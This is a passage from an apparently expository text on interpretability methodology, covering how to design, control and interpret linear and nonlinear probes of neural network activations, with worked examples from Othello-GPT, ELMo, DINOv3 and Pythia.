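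The probe is usually a logistic regression for a yes/no label or a ridge regression for a number. Both add a penalty, λ|w|², to the average loss, where w is the list of probe weights. The penalty matters most when data are scarce, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, when the activations have more entries than there are training examples. Marks's activations, for example, had 5,120 entries, and the training set had about 2,400 statements.

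The right penalty strength, λ, depends on the scale of the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same λ for a pretrained image model and an untrained copy, and obtained an R² of 0.88 for the pretrained model and 0.33 for the untrained one. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the probe needed larger weights, which increased the penalty. When the researchers instead chose λ by cross-validation, which compares values on held-out parts of the training data, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. Using the same λ for both models had caused more than half of the apparent gain from training.

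Finally, the researcher scores the probe on held-out data, and then on data that differ in a way that should not affect the label. Marks trained a probe for truth on statements that began with "Alice:" and found that it worked on statements that began with "Bob:". A probe trained on plain statements worked less well on statements containing "not".

### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The test score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is producing part of the score, for example because the researcher picked the layer that did best on the test set. Shuffling individual labels won't reveal near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets, because each copy gets its own random label. To detect them, the researcher can give each group of related inputs a single random label, which a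 probe can predict better than chance on test data only if it has seen the group in training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

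On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence of nonlinear signal. The linear probe also memorised a great deal. Limiting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its score on the real task by 0.2 points and raised its selectivity to 33.0.

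Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that took ELMo's word embeddings as input:

| Activations | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The untrained network scored within a point of the trained ones because most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag. The second layer scored slightly lower than the first on the real task, but its probe had less access to word identity and must have relied more on other information.

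The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The untrained network's score of 20.6 shows that this interpretation is too strong. Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because each word has a fixed random tag and the activations encode the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a prompt-based probe, which looked the most selective on other tests, scored 74.48% on a control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues add that the ideal model for a control task only memorises, whereas a real tagger must handle words like "love" that can be a noun or a verb.

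A control is more informative if it matches the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

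Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a probe can recover when the network has learned nothing, but this baseline can be very weak. In the Othello experiments, probes on an untrained network classified squares as black, white or empty with 34–37% accuracy, while always guessing the most common state for each square and move number gave 61.8%.

A baseline trained only on the input shows whether a probe could score as well without the network. The baseline can be a logistic regression on word counts for text, or a linear probe on raw pixels for images. Kutluozen and colleagues' pixel probe predicted the positions of objects in their cartoon scenes with an R² of 0.995, while no probe on the pretrained models they tested exceeded 0.93. High scores on that task are therefore not evidence that the models computed the positions.

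Text-only cues can explain near-perfect scores in safety research too. *The Illusion of Intent* tests probes that detect malicious requests and finds that removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no signal scores 0.5, so these probes were now ranking most harmless prompts as more malicious than the malicious ones. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. After partly separating the prompts' purpose from their format, it finds that the probes responded mainly to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

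Neither result shows that the models lack the feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that when two properties predict the training labels equally well, a probe tends to rely on the easier one. To look for the harder property, a researcher has to train a new probe on data where the easier property doesn't predict the label.

### A low score caused by the label

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from the moves so far. Two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a move can flip enclosed pieces to the other colour. The network's input never included the board, so Li and colleagues tested whether it had learned to track the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes succeeded and linear ones did poorly, which suggested that the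 network represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues used the same network but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the piece belongs to the player about to move. They report the following accuracies for the eight layers:

| Probe | Labels | First layer | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.4–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6–98.7% |
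| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same figures for the new labels, and a linear probe worked even on a one-layer network.

Linear probes fail on the original labels because colour is the exclusive or of ownership and turn. A linear probe can miss an exclusive or even if it can decode both inputs.

The plateau at 75% fits this explanation. On average over a 60-move game, about 46% of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece at random would score 46% + 27% = 73%. Slight tendencies for each colour to occupy certain squares could account for the remaining 2 percentage points.

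The same reasoning suggests testing other low scores by splitting the dataset and training a separate linear probe on each half. On moves where black is about to play, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a probe trained only on those moves should predict colour very well. A probe trained only on white's moves should do the same with its weights reversed. If probes succeed within each half but fail on the full dataset, the label probably combines a linearly decodable feature with the variable used to split the data.

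Li and colleagues correctly found that a nonlinear probe could recover colour when a linear one could not, but this does not show that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Labelling pieces "mine" or "yours" instead raised the linear probe's score, and Nanda and colleagues also showed that adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves accordingly.

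A researcher who tries enough new labels will eventually find one that scores well, so a new label should have a reason behind it and be tested on data not used to choose it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in the distance, but gravitational force depends on the squared distance, which is a reason to use that as the label.

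A low score can also mean that the information is absent, has not yet reached the chosen token, or is encoded nonlinearly, or that the penalty is too strong or the training set too small. A nonlinear probe helps distinguish these cases.

### Why random features can produce a high score

An untrained layer can support a good linear probe if it is wide enough. Let its d neurons compute ψ(x; ω₁), …, ψ(x; ω_d), where x is the input and each ωᵢ is a random set of weights. Suppose that the target z can be written as a weighted average over all the neurons that might have been drawn:

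z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ(x; ω)]

A linear probe can give neuron i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d. It then computes the average of β(ωᵢ)·ψ(x; ωᵢ) over the neurons that the layer actually has, which is an ordinary sample estimate of z(x). The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest possible size of ψ and R² is the mean of β². To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

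d ≥ K²R²/(ε·δ)

With K = 1, R² = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, this gives 500 neurons, none of which had to learn anything about z.

R is typically small for targets that change gradually with the input and large for oscillating ones, which is why the result covers "almost any smooth target". The result guarantees that good weights exist, but a probe may not find them from a limited number of examples. The required width may also be enormous. In Moniri and colleagues' analysis, the width of the untrained layer grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, and the layer supported only linear functions of the input.

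Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a high probe score can come from two very different kinds of network. In one, which they call a linear world model, the chosen features account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the features are readable but occupy a small part of a large representation that is mostly unrelated to them. The paper proposes three measurements to distinguish the two kinds.

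### Reverse R², spectral concentration and transfer

A linear probe predicts the features z from the activation h, and its score is the forward R². Reverse R² measures how well a linear regression predicts the activation from the features:

reverse R² = 1 − E|h − (W·z + m)|² / E|h − E[h]|²

Here the matrix W and constant vector m minimise the error. Lampinen and colleagues measured this share of variance for one feature, and the formula extends it to several at once. If an activation contains k features with variance 1 and M unrelated entries with variance s², forward R² is 1 and reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). With two features and 198 unrelated entries, all with variance 1, reverse R² is only 0.01.

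Because W·z can vary in at most k directions, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the top k principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a fraction of this ceiling. For one pretrained model, reverse R² was 0.212 and the ceiling for 12 features was 0.609, so the features explained 35% of the maximum variance that 12 features could linearly explain.

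Spectral concentration is the reverse R² for the top k principal components after rescaling each to variance 1. It equals the fraction of each component's variance that is linear in the features, averaged over the k components. The transfer test trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another.

The researchers first tried these measures on a simulation with two features. The features passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions into a small neural network, which had to recover the features through a linear readout. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 with and without weight decay, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. An untrained network of this width also had a forward R² close to 1, but its reverse R² was about 0.2.

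Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to have this effect. Reading a feature from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so a penalty on those weights encourages the network to give the feature more variance. In the network trained with weight decay, the top two principal components contained 99.57% of the variance.

The other two measures were less decisive at this width. The untrained network had a spectral concentration of 0.71, and probes on it extrapolated to feature values outside the training range almost as well as probes on trained networks.

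To test pretrained models, the researchers built SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes in two styles, and probed the positions of four people and two animals. The table gives each result for the pretrained model, then for the same architecture without training. The last column is the correlation between true and predicted positions when a probe trained on one style is applied to the other.

| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
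|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Training clearly increased the share of variance that object positions explain, but it stayed far below 1. The three DINOv3 models, listed from smallest to largest, show that positions can be easier to decode from a larger model even when they explain a smaller share of its variance. For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the untrained version scored higher than the pretrained one on both forward R² and transfer. Kutluozen and colleagues exclude ResNet-50 from their overall counts because its untrained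 version has uncalibrated normalisation layers.

The pattern held on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, where pretrained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7–11%. It did not hold on dSprites, a set of simple shapes on plain backgrounds. There, the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 had a higher forward R² than the untrained version (0.42 against 0.16) but a lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained activations varied mostly along one or two directions and followed the pixels, which depend heavily on the shape's position and size. A high reverse R² is therefore not proof of learning. The comparison also depends on how the researcher encodes the features. For two of six combinations of model and benchmark, changing the encoding changed which version scored higher.

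A feature can have a low reverse R² and still be linearly represented and used by the model. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks explained only about 5% of the variance, yet a linear classifier decoded it without error, and editing it changed the output. In a large language model, any single feature probably explains very little of the variance. Reverse R² is therefore most useful for testing the stronger claim that a model's activations are organised mainly around a particular set of features.

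### Exclusive-or features that linear probes can read

A probe can also score highly on a feature that the network has no obvious reason to represent. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often linearly represents their exclusive or (XOR) as well. Marks doubted this and tested it on Llama-2-13B. The inputs were true and false statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on a middle layer could tell almost perfectly whether an input began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both.

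Marks then subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each of their activations, and did the same for the other statements using their own mean. By the theorem in *LEACE*, this removes all linear information about whether a statement contains "not", but the exclusive or remained linearly decodable. Probes also succeeded on the exclusive or of other unrelated pairs, such as whether a text contained "true" and whether it ended in "banana".

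These results raise a problem for probes trained on narrow data. As in Yang and colleagues' analysis of shape and colour, a probe for truth trained only on "Bob:" statements also picks up the exclusive or of truth and "Alice:". It should therefore do worse on "Alice:" statements, and no better than chance if the truth and exclusive-or directions have equal variance. The successful transfer from "Alice:" to "Bob:" suggests that the exclusive-or direction had less variance than the truth direction. In a principal component analysis, "Alice:" and "not" appeared among the top three components, but their exclusive or became visible only after the sixth.

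Linear probes do not recover the exclusive or of two features in every model. A linear probe can always reach 75% accuracy on a balanced exclusive or, so only a higher score is evidence that the model represents it linearly. One commenter tested another model on product reviews and reached over 90% for each feature but no more than 75% for their exclusive or. Othello-GPT also appears to be an exception, because linear probes fail on colour, which is the exclusive or of ownership and turn.

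A reply to Marks proves that the strongest version of the claim is impossible. For a linear probe to read the exclusive or of every subset of n features, the activation needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. An activation with 5,120 dimensions can therefore support this for at most about 24 independent features.

Marks and the commenters proposed several explanations:

- **Chance.** Random nonlinear functions of two features might make their exclusive or readable. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, after which probes no longer beat 75%. A commenter's simulation with random networks produced readable exclusive ors only when the input contained many copies of each feature.
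- **Correlated features.** The model may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with the exclusive or, and a probe can add them up. Marks favoured this explanation but found it surprising that the sum would be so accurate for arbitrary pairs.
- **Interference.** The model may write one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention head. Even a small difference is enough for a probe if it is consistent.
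- **Precomputation.** Early layers may compute many combinations in case later layers need them.
- **Shared circuits.** Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a small network that computes whether both members of each pair of inputs are present. In *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, an earlier post on this model, Newgas reports that every neuron contributed to every output. Newgas argues that such a circuit makes all logical combinations of two inputs linearly decodable, including the exclusive or.

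The shuffled-weights result makes pure chance an unlikely explanation for Llama-2-13B, but the experiments do not show which of the other explanations are true, and several may be. In most of them, the exclusive or is a side effect of other computation, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly even if no later layer uses it.

### What each pattern of scores supports

The table assumes a correct split and a penalty chosen separately for each set of activations.

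| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The linear probe does no better than a constant guess | This label is not linearly decodable at this layer and position with this much data. The information may be absent or nonlinear. |
| The probe fails on all the data but succeeds within each value of a second variable | The label probably combines a linearly decodable feature with that variable. Try a new label. |
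| An exclusive or of balanced features scores about 75% | There is no evidence of a linear code for it, since detecting "at least one" scores as much. |
| The score is high, but a text-only or pixel baseline matches it | The label is easy to predict from the input, so the score does not show that the network computed it. |
| The score is high, but an untrained network matches it | The architecture and input are enough to make the feature decodable. |
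| The score is high, but so is the score on a control task | The probe may be relying on memorised words or groups. Use fewer effective parameters or a control aimed at the suspected shortcut. |
| The score is high on held-out data but collapses on shifted data | The probe relies on a cue that changed, or the feature's direction depends on context. |
| The score beats all baselines and survives relevant shifts | The feature is linearly decodable in the conditions tested. Whether the network uses it requires an intervention. |
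| Forward R² is high and reverse R² is low | The features are readable but explain little of the variance. They may still be linearly written and used. |
| Forward and reverse R² are both high, and well above those of an untrained network and the raw input | Training has given these features a large share of the variance. |

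## Choosing a nonlinear probe and interpreting the gap

When a linear probe scores poorly, the natural next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations and labels. The probe gap is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's. A positive gap may mean that the activation stores the feature in a curved form, or that it stores only other features from which the probe computed this one. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters.

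### The dispute over probe complexity

Suppose a layer only copies the network's input. A large neural network trained on that layer could learn to recognise almost any property of the input, so its success would not show what the probed network had computed. Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks to address this problem, and many researchers avoid it by using only linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a nonlinear probe may solve the task independently. In the paper's preliminary tests, nonlinear probes scored higher but led to the same conclusions about how the models compared and how accuracy changed across layers.

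*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the opposite policy of always using the probe that scores best. Let T be the label and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation. The information that the activation carries about the label is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). A real probe q has an average log loss H_q(T|R), which equals H(T|R) plus a penalty for falling short of the ideal reader. The penalty is never negative, so

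I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Apart from sampling error, every probe underestimates the information an activation contains about a feature, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activation encoding the feature, because the probe can predict new labels only from information in the activation.

The paper also proves that if no two sentences produce the same activations, a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about any linguistic label as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the network. The paper says simple probes may be useful for measuring how easy the information is to extract, but it does not define such a measure.

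Real probes also fall well short of the ideal. For each estimate, the paper trained 50 neural network probes and kept the best. It compared activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText vectors, which don't change with a word's context. For English, uncertainty about part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. For Tamil, with only 6,329 training words, the remaining uncertainty was 0.58 bits with BERT and 0.47 with fastText. BERT's activation identifies the word, so it cannot contain less information about part of speech than the word's fastText vector. The best BERT probe for Tamil therefore missed at least about 0.11 bits.

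Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that information theory does support the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They also compare control tasks with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which measures how much information an activation adds beyond a version of itself stripped of context. The two methods have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and in experiments they largely agreed about which probes to use.

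The information-theoretic argument is sound if the question is whether the information is present. To find out how a feature is stored, a researcher also needs to know what a probe with limited resources can recover. Two proposals from 2020 are attempts to measure this.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with one who may use only rules from a chosen family V. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that rules in the family can approach:

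H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)]

The usable information is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss a prediction rule in V can achieve without using X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest loss it can achieve using X. If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information I(X;Y). If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of Y.

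Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much ordinary information as the original but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing cannot add to the ordinary information.

The exclusive or of s₁ and s₂ has an entropy of 1 bit, and the best linear probe does no better than chance, so the linear family gets 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Quadratic probes can use the product s₁s₂, so their loss can come arbitrarily close to 0 and the quadratic family gets 1 bit. The probe gap is therefore 1 bit. If the next layer computes the product with two ReLU neurons, as in the earlier construction, the linear family also gets 1 bit from that layer and the gap disappears.

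This definition makes explicit that a gap depends on the two probe families and the score. For example, when the weekdays lie on a circle and the label is whether the day is Monday, linear probes recover all 0.59 bits of the label, so there is no gap in log loss, although there is one in squared error.

The estimate also depends on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples by two terms, one of which grows with the richness of the probe family and typically shrinks as 1/√N. The nonlinear probe's estimate is therefore usually less certain than the linear probe's.

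### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe to decode it, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

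One way to count this cost is the variational code, which treats the probe's weights as uncertain:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the average is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the length of the code for the probe, and the second is the length of the code for the labels given the probe.

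The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. She and Bob train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the data run out. The total is

L = t₁·log₂ K + Σᵢ (log loss on block i + 1 of the probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

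A probe that learns from few examples gets a short code.

For a small calculation, take 1,600 balanced yes/no labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Suppose the two probes have these losses, in bits per label:

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
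| 800 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The linear code takes 100 + 60 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 860 bits, and the nonlinear code takes 100 + 100 + 180 + 200 + 160 = 740. With only the first 800 labels, the linear code would have taken 460 bits and the nonlinear code 580. The preferred probe therefore changes with the size of the dataset, even though the activations are the same.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and their control task, which uses random tags. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits). Training also pruned unneeded neurons from the probe, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Description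 length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten probe settings tested, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight.

The two codes usually agree, but not for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) in the paper's comparison of trained ELMo with a partly randomised version. For the second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the randomised one (54.3), whereas the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65).

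Both measures reflect how hard it is for a probe to extract information, which may differ from how hard it is for the network. Training fits the next layer's weights on far more data than is used to train a probe, so later layers may easily use an encoding that a probe needs many examples to learn.

### Families of nonlinear probe

A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of entries to a linear probe:

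f(h) = hᵀAh + w·h + b

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, show when this is the right form. If the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the best classifier is quadratic, with

A = −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹)

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. If the covariances are equal, A is zero and a linear probe is enough. For example, suppose both classes have mean 0 along one direction, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. A quadratic probe can rank the inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUC of about 0.70.

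The difficulty is that a full quadratic probe on d entries has d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 coefficients. The table compares it with other probes.

| Probe | Coefficients for d = 64 | Coefficients for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65 | 4,097 |
| Rank-one quadratic | 196 | 12,292 |
| Neural network with 64 hidden neurons | 4,225 | 262,273 |
| Full quadratic | 2,145 | 8,394,753 |

A full quadratic probe without a penalty can fit random labels if it has too few examples, just as a linear probe can. For a representation with 4,096 entries, it would need more than 8.4 million labelled examples before a perfect training score was informative. Penalizing the coefficients makes smaller datasets usable, but the result then depends heavily on the penalty. Kernel methods can fit the same quadratic rules without storing every coefficient, which saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of examples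 needed.

Reducing the activation to its top 64 principal components brings the count back to 2,145, but can discard features with little variance. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried this on the open language model Pythia-410m, with singular or plural as the label. A quadratic probe on the reduced activation had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) of 0.855, compared with 0.929 for a linear probe on the full activation.

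Low-rank quadratic probes limit the form of the rule instead. A rank-r probe replaces hᵀAh with a sum of r products of two weighted sums:

f(h) = Σⱼ αⱼ·(uⱼ·h + pⱼ)·(vⱼ·h + qⱼ) + w·h + b

With r = 1, this probe can compute the exclusive or of any two linearly decodable features. Lee and Kondor also tested the probe on the area of a rectangle, which is width times height, with both quantities embedded in 64 dimensions. The linear probe had an R² of 0.853, the rank-one probe 0.984 and the full quadratic probe 1.000.

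A low-rank probe can miss other kinds of structure. For example, the squared length of an activation is a sum of d squares, so a few products cannot reproduce it. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) tried to use the inputs of transformer feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, to predict their outputs. Adding a rank-16 product term to the best linear map raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median block and by at most 0.13. The gain was almost uncorrelated with how much the linear map left unexplained.

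Some probes are quadratic even though their definitions don't make this obvious. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) examines a probe that fits a subspace to each class and assigns an activation h to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it. That class also has the largest |P·h|², where P projects onto the class's subspace, and |P·h|² is a quadratic function of h. In image networks trained on partly shuffled labels, a linear probe beat the angle probe in some cases and lost to it in others. Neither result measures nonlinearity cleanly, because the angle probe has no linear term and so does not include linear rules as a special case.

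Kernel probes compare a new activation with the training examples. With the common radial basis function kernel, the influence of training example hᵢ is exp(−γ|h − hᵢ|²), so nearer examples have more influence, and γ sets how quickly influence falls with distance. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses such a probe alongside a linear probe with 513 coefficients and a neural network with about 32,900. The paper first rescales every embedding to length 1, which removes any feature stored in the length. This step would discard the code used by some of the recurrent networks described earlier, which store items by scale.

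Small neural networks can draw almost any boundary if they have enough hidden neurons, and the researcher does not have to guess the boundary's form. But training may stop at a poor solution, and it gives different results from different random starts.

Decision trees split the data on one entry at a time, so their results depend on the coordinates. On the exclusive-or square, no single split on s₁ or s₂ improves on guessing, so the usual algorithm, which picks the best next split, has no basis for choosing the first one. Rotating the square by 45 degrees preserves the information but lets a single split isolate one corner, which gives the algorithm a useful first step. Trees are better suited to layers whose entries are individual neurons than to activations with arbitrary coordinates.

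### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor use this dependence on coordinates to derive a rule for choosing probes. Consider two models whose last hidden layers both have d entries. On input x, their activations are h(x) and h*(x), and their linear output layers compute the scores M·h(x) and M*·h*(x). Suppose the two models' scores are equal for every input, both output matrices have rank d, and the first model's activations span all d dimensions.

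It is then possible to pick d outputs whose weights are linearly independent in both models and stack them into invertible matrices B and B*. Equal scores mean that B*·h*(x) = B·h(x), so

h*(x) = (B*)⁻¹·B·h(x)

One fixed matrix therefore converts the first model's activations into the second's for every input. If the output layers also add constants, the conversion may add a constant vector, making it affine. If the models agree only approximately, with a mean squared difference of ε² between their scores, some linear conversion has a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of M*.

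Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe for one model should have a counterpart that gives the same scores on the other. The family of probes must therefore be stable under affine maps, meaning that if it contains f(h), it also contains f(Ah + c) for every invertible matrix A and every vector c. They also require that the family contain all sums and multiples of its members and that a finite number of coefficients specify each member. They prove that, apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only continuous families that meet all three conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and full quadratic probes are degree 2.

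With one variable, replacing u with au + c in u² gives a²u² + 2acu + c², which is still quadratic. The same replacement in exp(u) gives multiples of exp(2u), exp(3u) and so on as a changes, and linear combinations of a finite list of functions can't produce them all.

Each higher degree of polynomial probe can detect something that lower degrees miss. On the circle of weekdays, a polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times. The odd-or-even label changes six times, so only a probe of degree three or higher can get all seven days right. The best quadratic probe gets six right, and the best linear probe gets five. Lee and Kondor tested this pattern on 2N points around a circle with alternating labels, for N from 2 to 8. Probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while probes of degree N reached 0.985–0.995 accuracy.

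The theorem is a weaker argument against neural network probes than it may seem, because they fail only its requirement about sums. Adding two networks with 64 hidden neurons each may take a network with 128. These probes do meet the requirement about affine changes, since a network's first layer can absorb any such change into its weights. Rank-one quadratic probes also fail the requirement about sums, and Lee and Kondor justify them separately by proving that an invertible change of coordinates preserves their rank.

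Their practical case against neural network probes is stronger. They applied 20 random affine changes to activations from Pythia-70m and retrained each probe after every change. The rank-one probe had a mean AUC of 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the changes. A neural network probe with a matched number of coefficients had a mean AUC of 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The proof that equivalent models differ by an affine map covers only the final layer. In their survey, Lee and colleagues also object to using other final-layer theorems as evidence about earlier layers. Hidden layers in models with identical outputs can differ in more complicated ways. For example, the two pairs of neurons both computed an exclusive or but could not be converted into each other. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify other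 families of probe. The theorem therefore does not require a quadratic probe in a middle layer, though it is a convenient choice there.

### A gap that the probe created

Lee and Kondor's largest improvement on real text was on subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes on Pythia activations to detect properties such as part of speech, tense, and singular or plural. They applied all 30 to both the subject and the verb, which gave 60 scores per pair, and trained a second probe on these scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the AUC for each type of second probe.

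| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic | Gain of rank-one over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe includes every rank-one probe as a special case, so its lower scores reflect overfitting. It had about 1,830 quadratic features and 4,000 training pairs, and its training AUC was at least 0.995 for every model. The rank-one probe's training and test scores differed by less than 0.03.

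To stop the probes from using clues about which sentence a word came from, Lee and Kondor always took the subject and the verb from different sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together, and neither activation could contain their agreement. Each activation encoded its own word's grammatical number linearly, and the second probe multiplied the two. The gain shows that a probe needs a product to combine these features, not that Pythia stores agreement nonlinearly.

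### Measuring the gap

Both probes should use the same training examples, test examples and layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) nearly meets this standard. It compares a neural network with three hidden layers to three kinds of linear probe on identical balanced data, and it uses validation data to tune the network and decide when to stop training. However, it chooses the best layer separately for each probe. That is sensible for building a detector, but the resulting gap may reflect a difference in layer as well as nonlinearity, so a researcher measuring the gap should compare the probes layer by layer.

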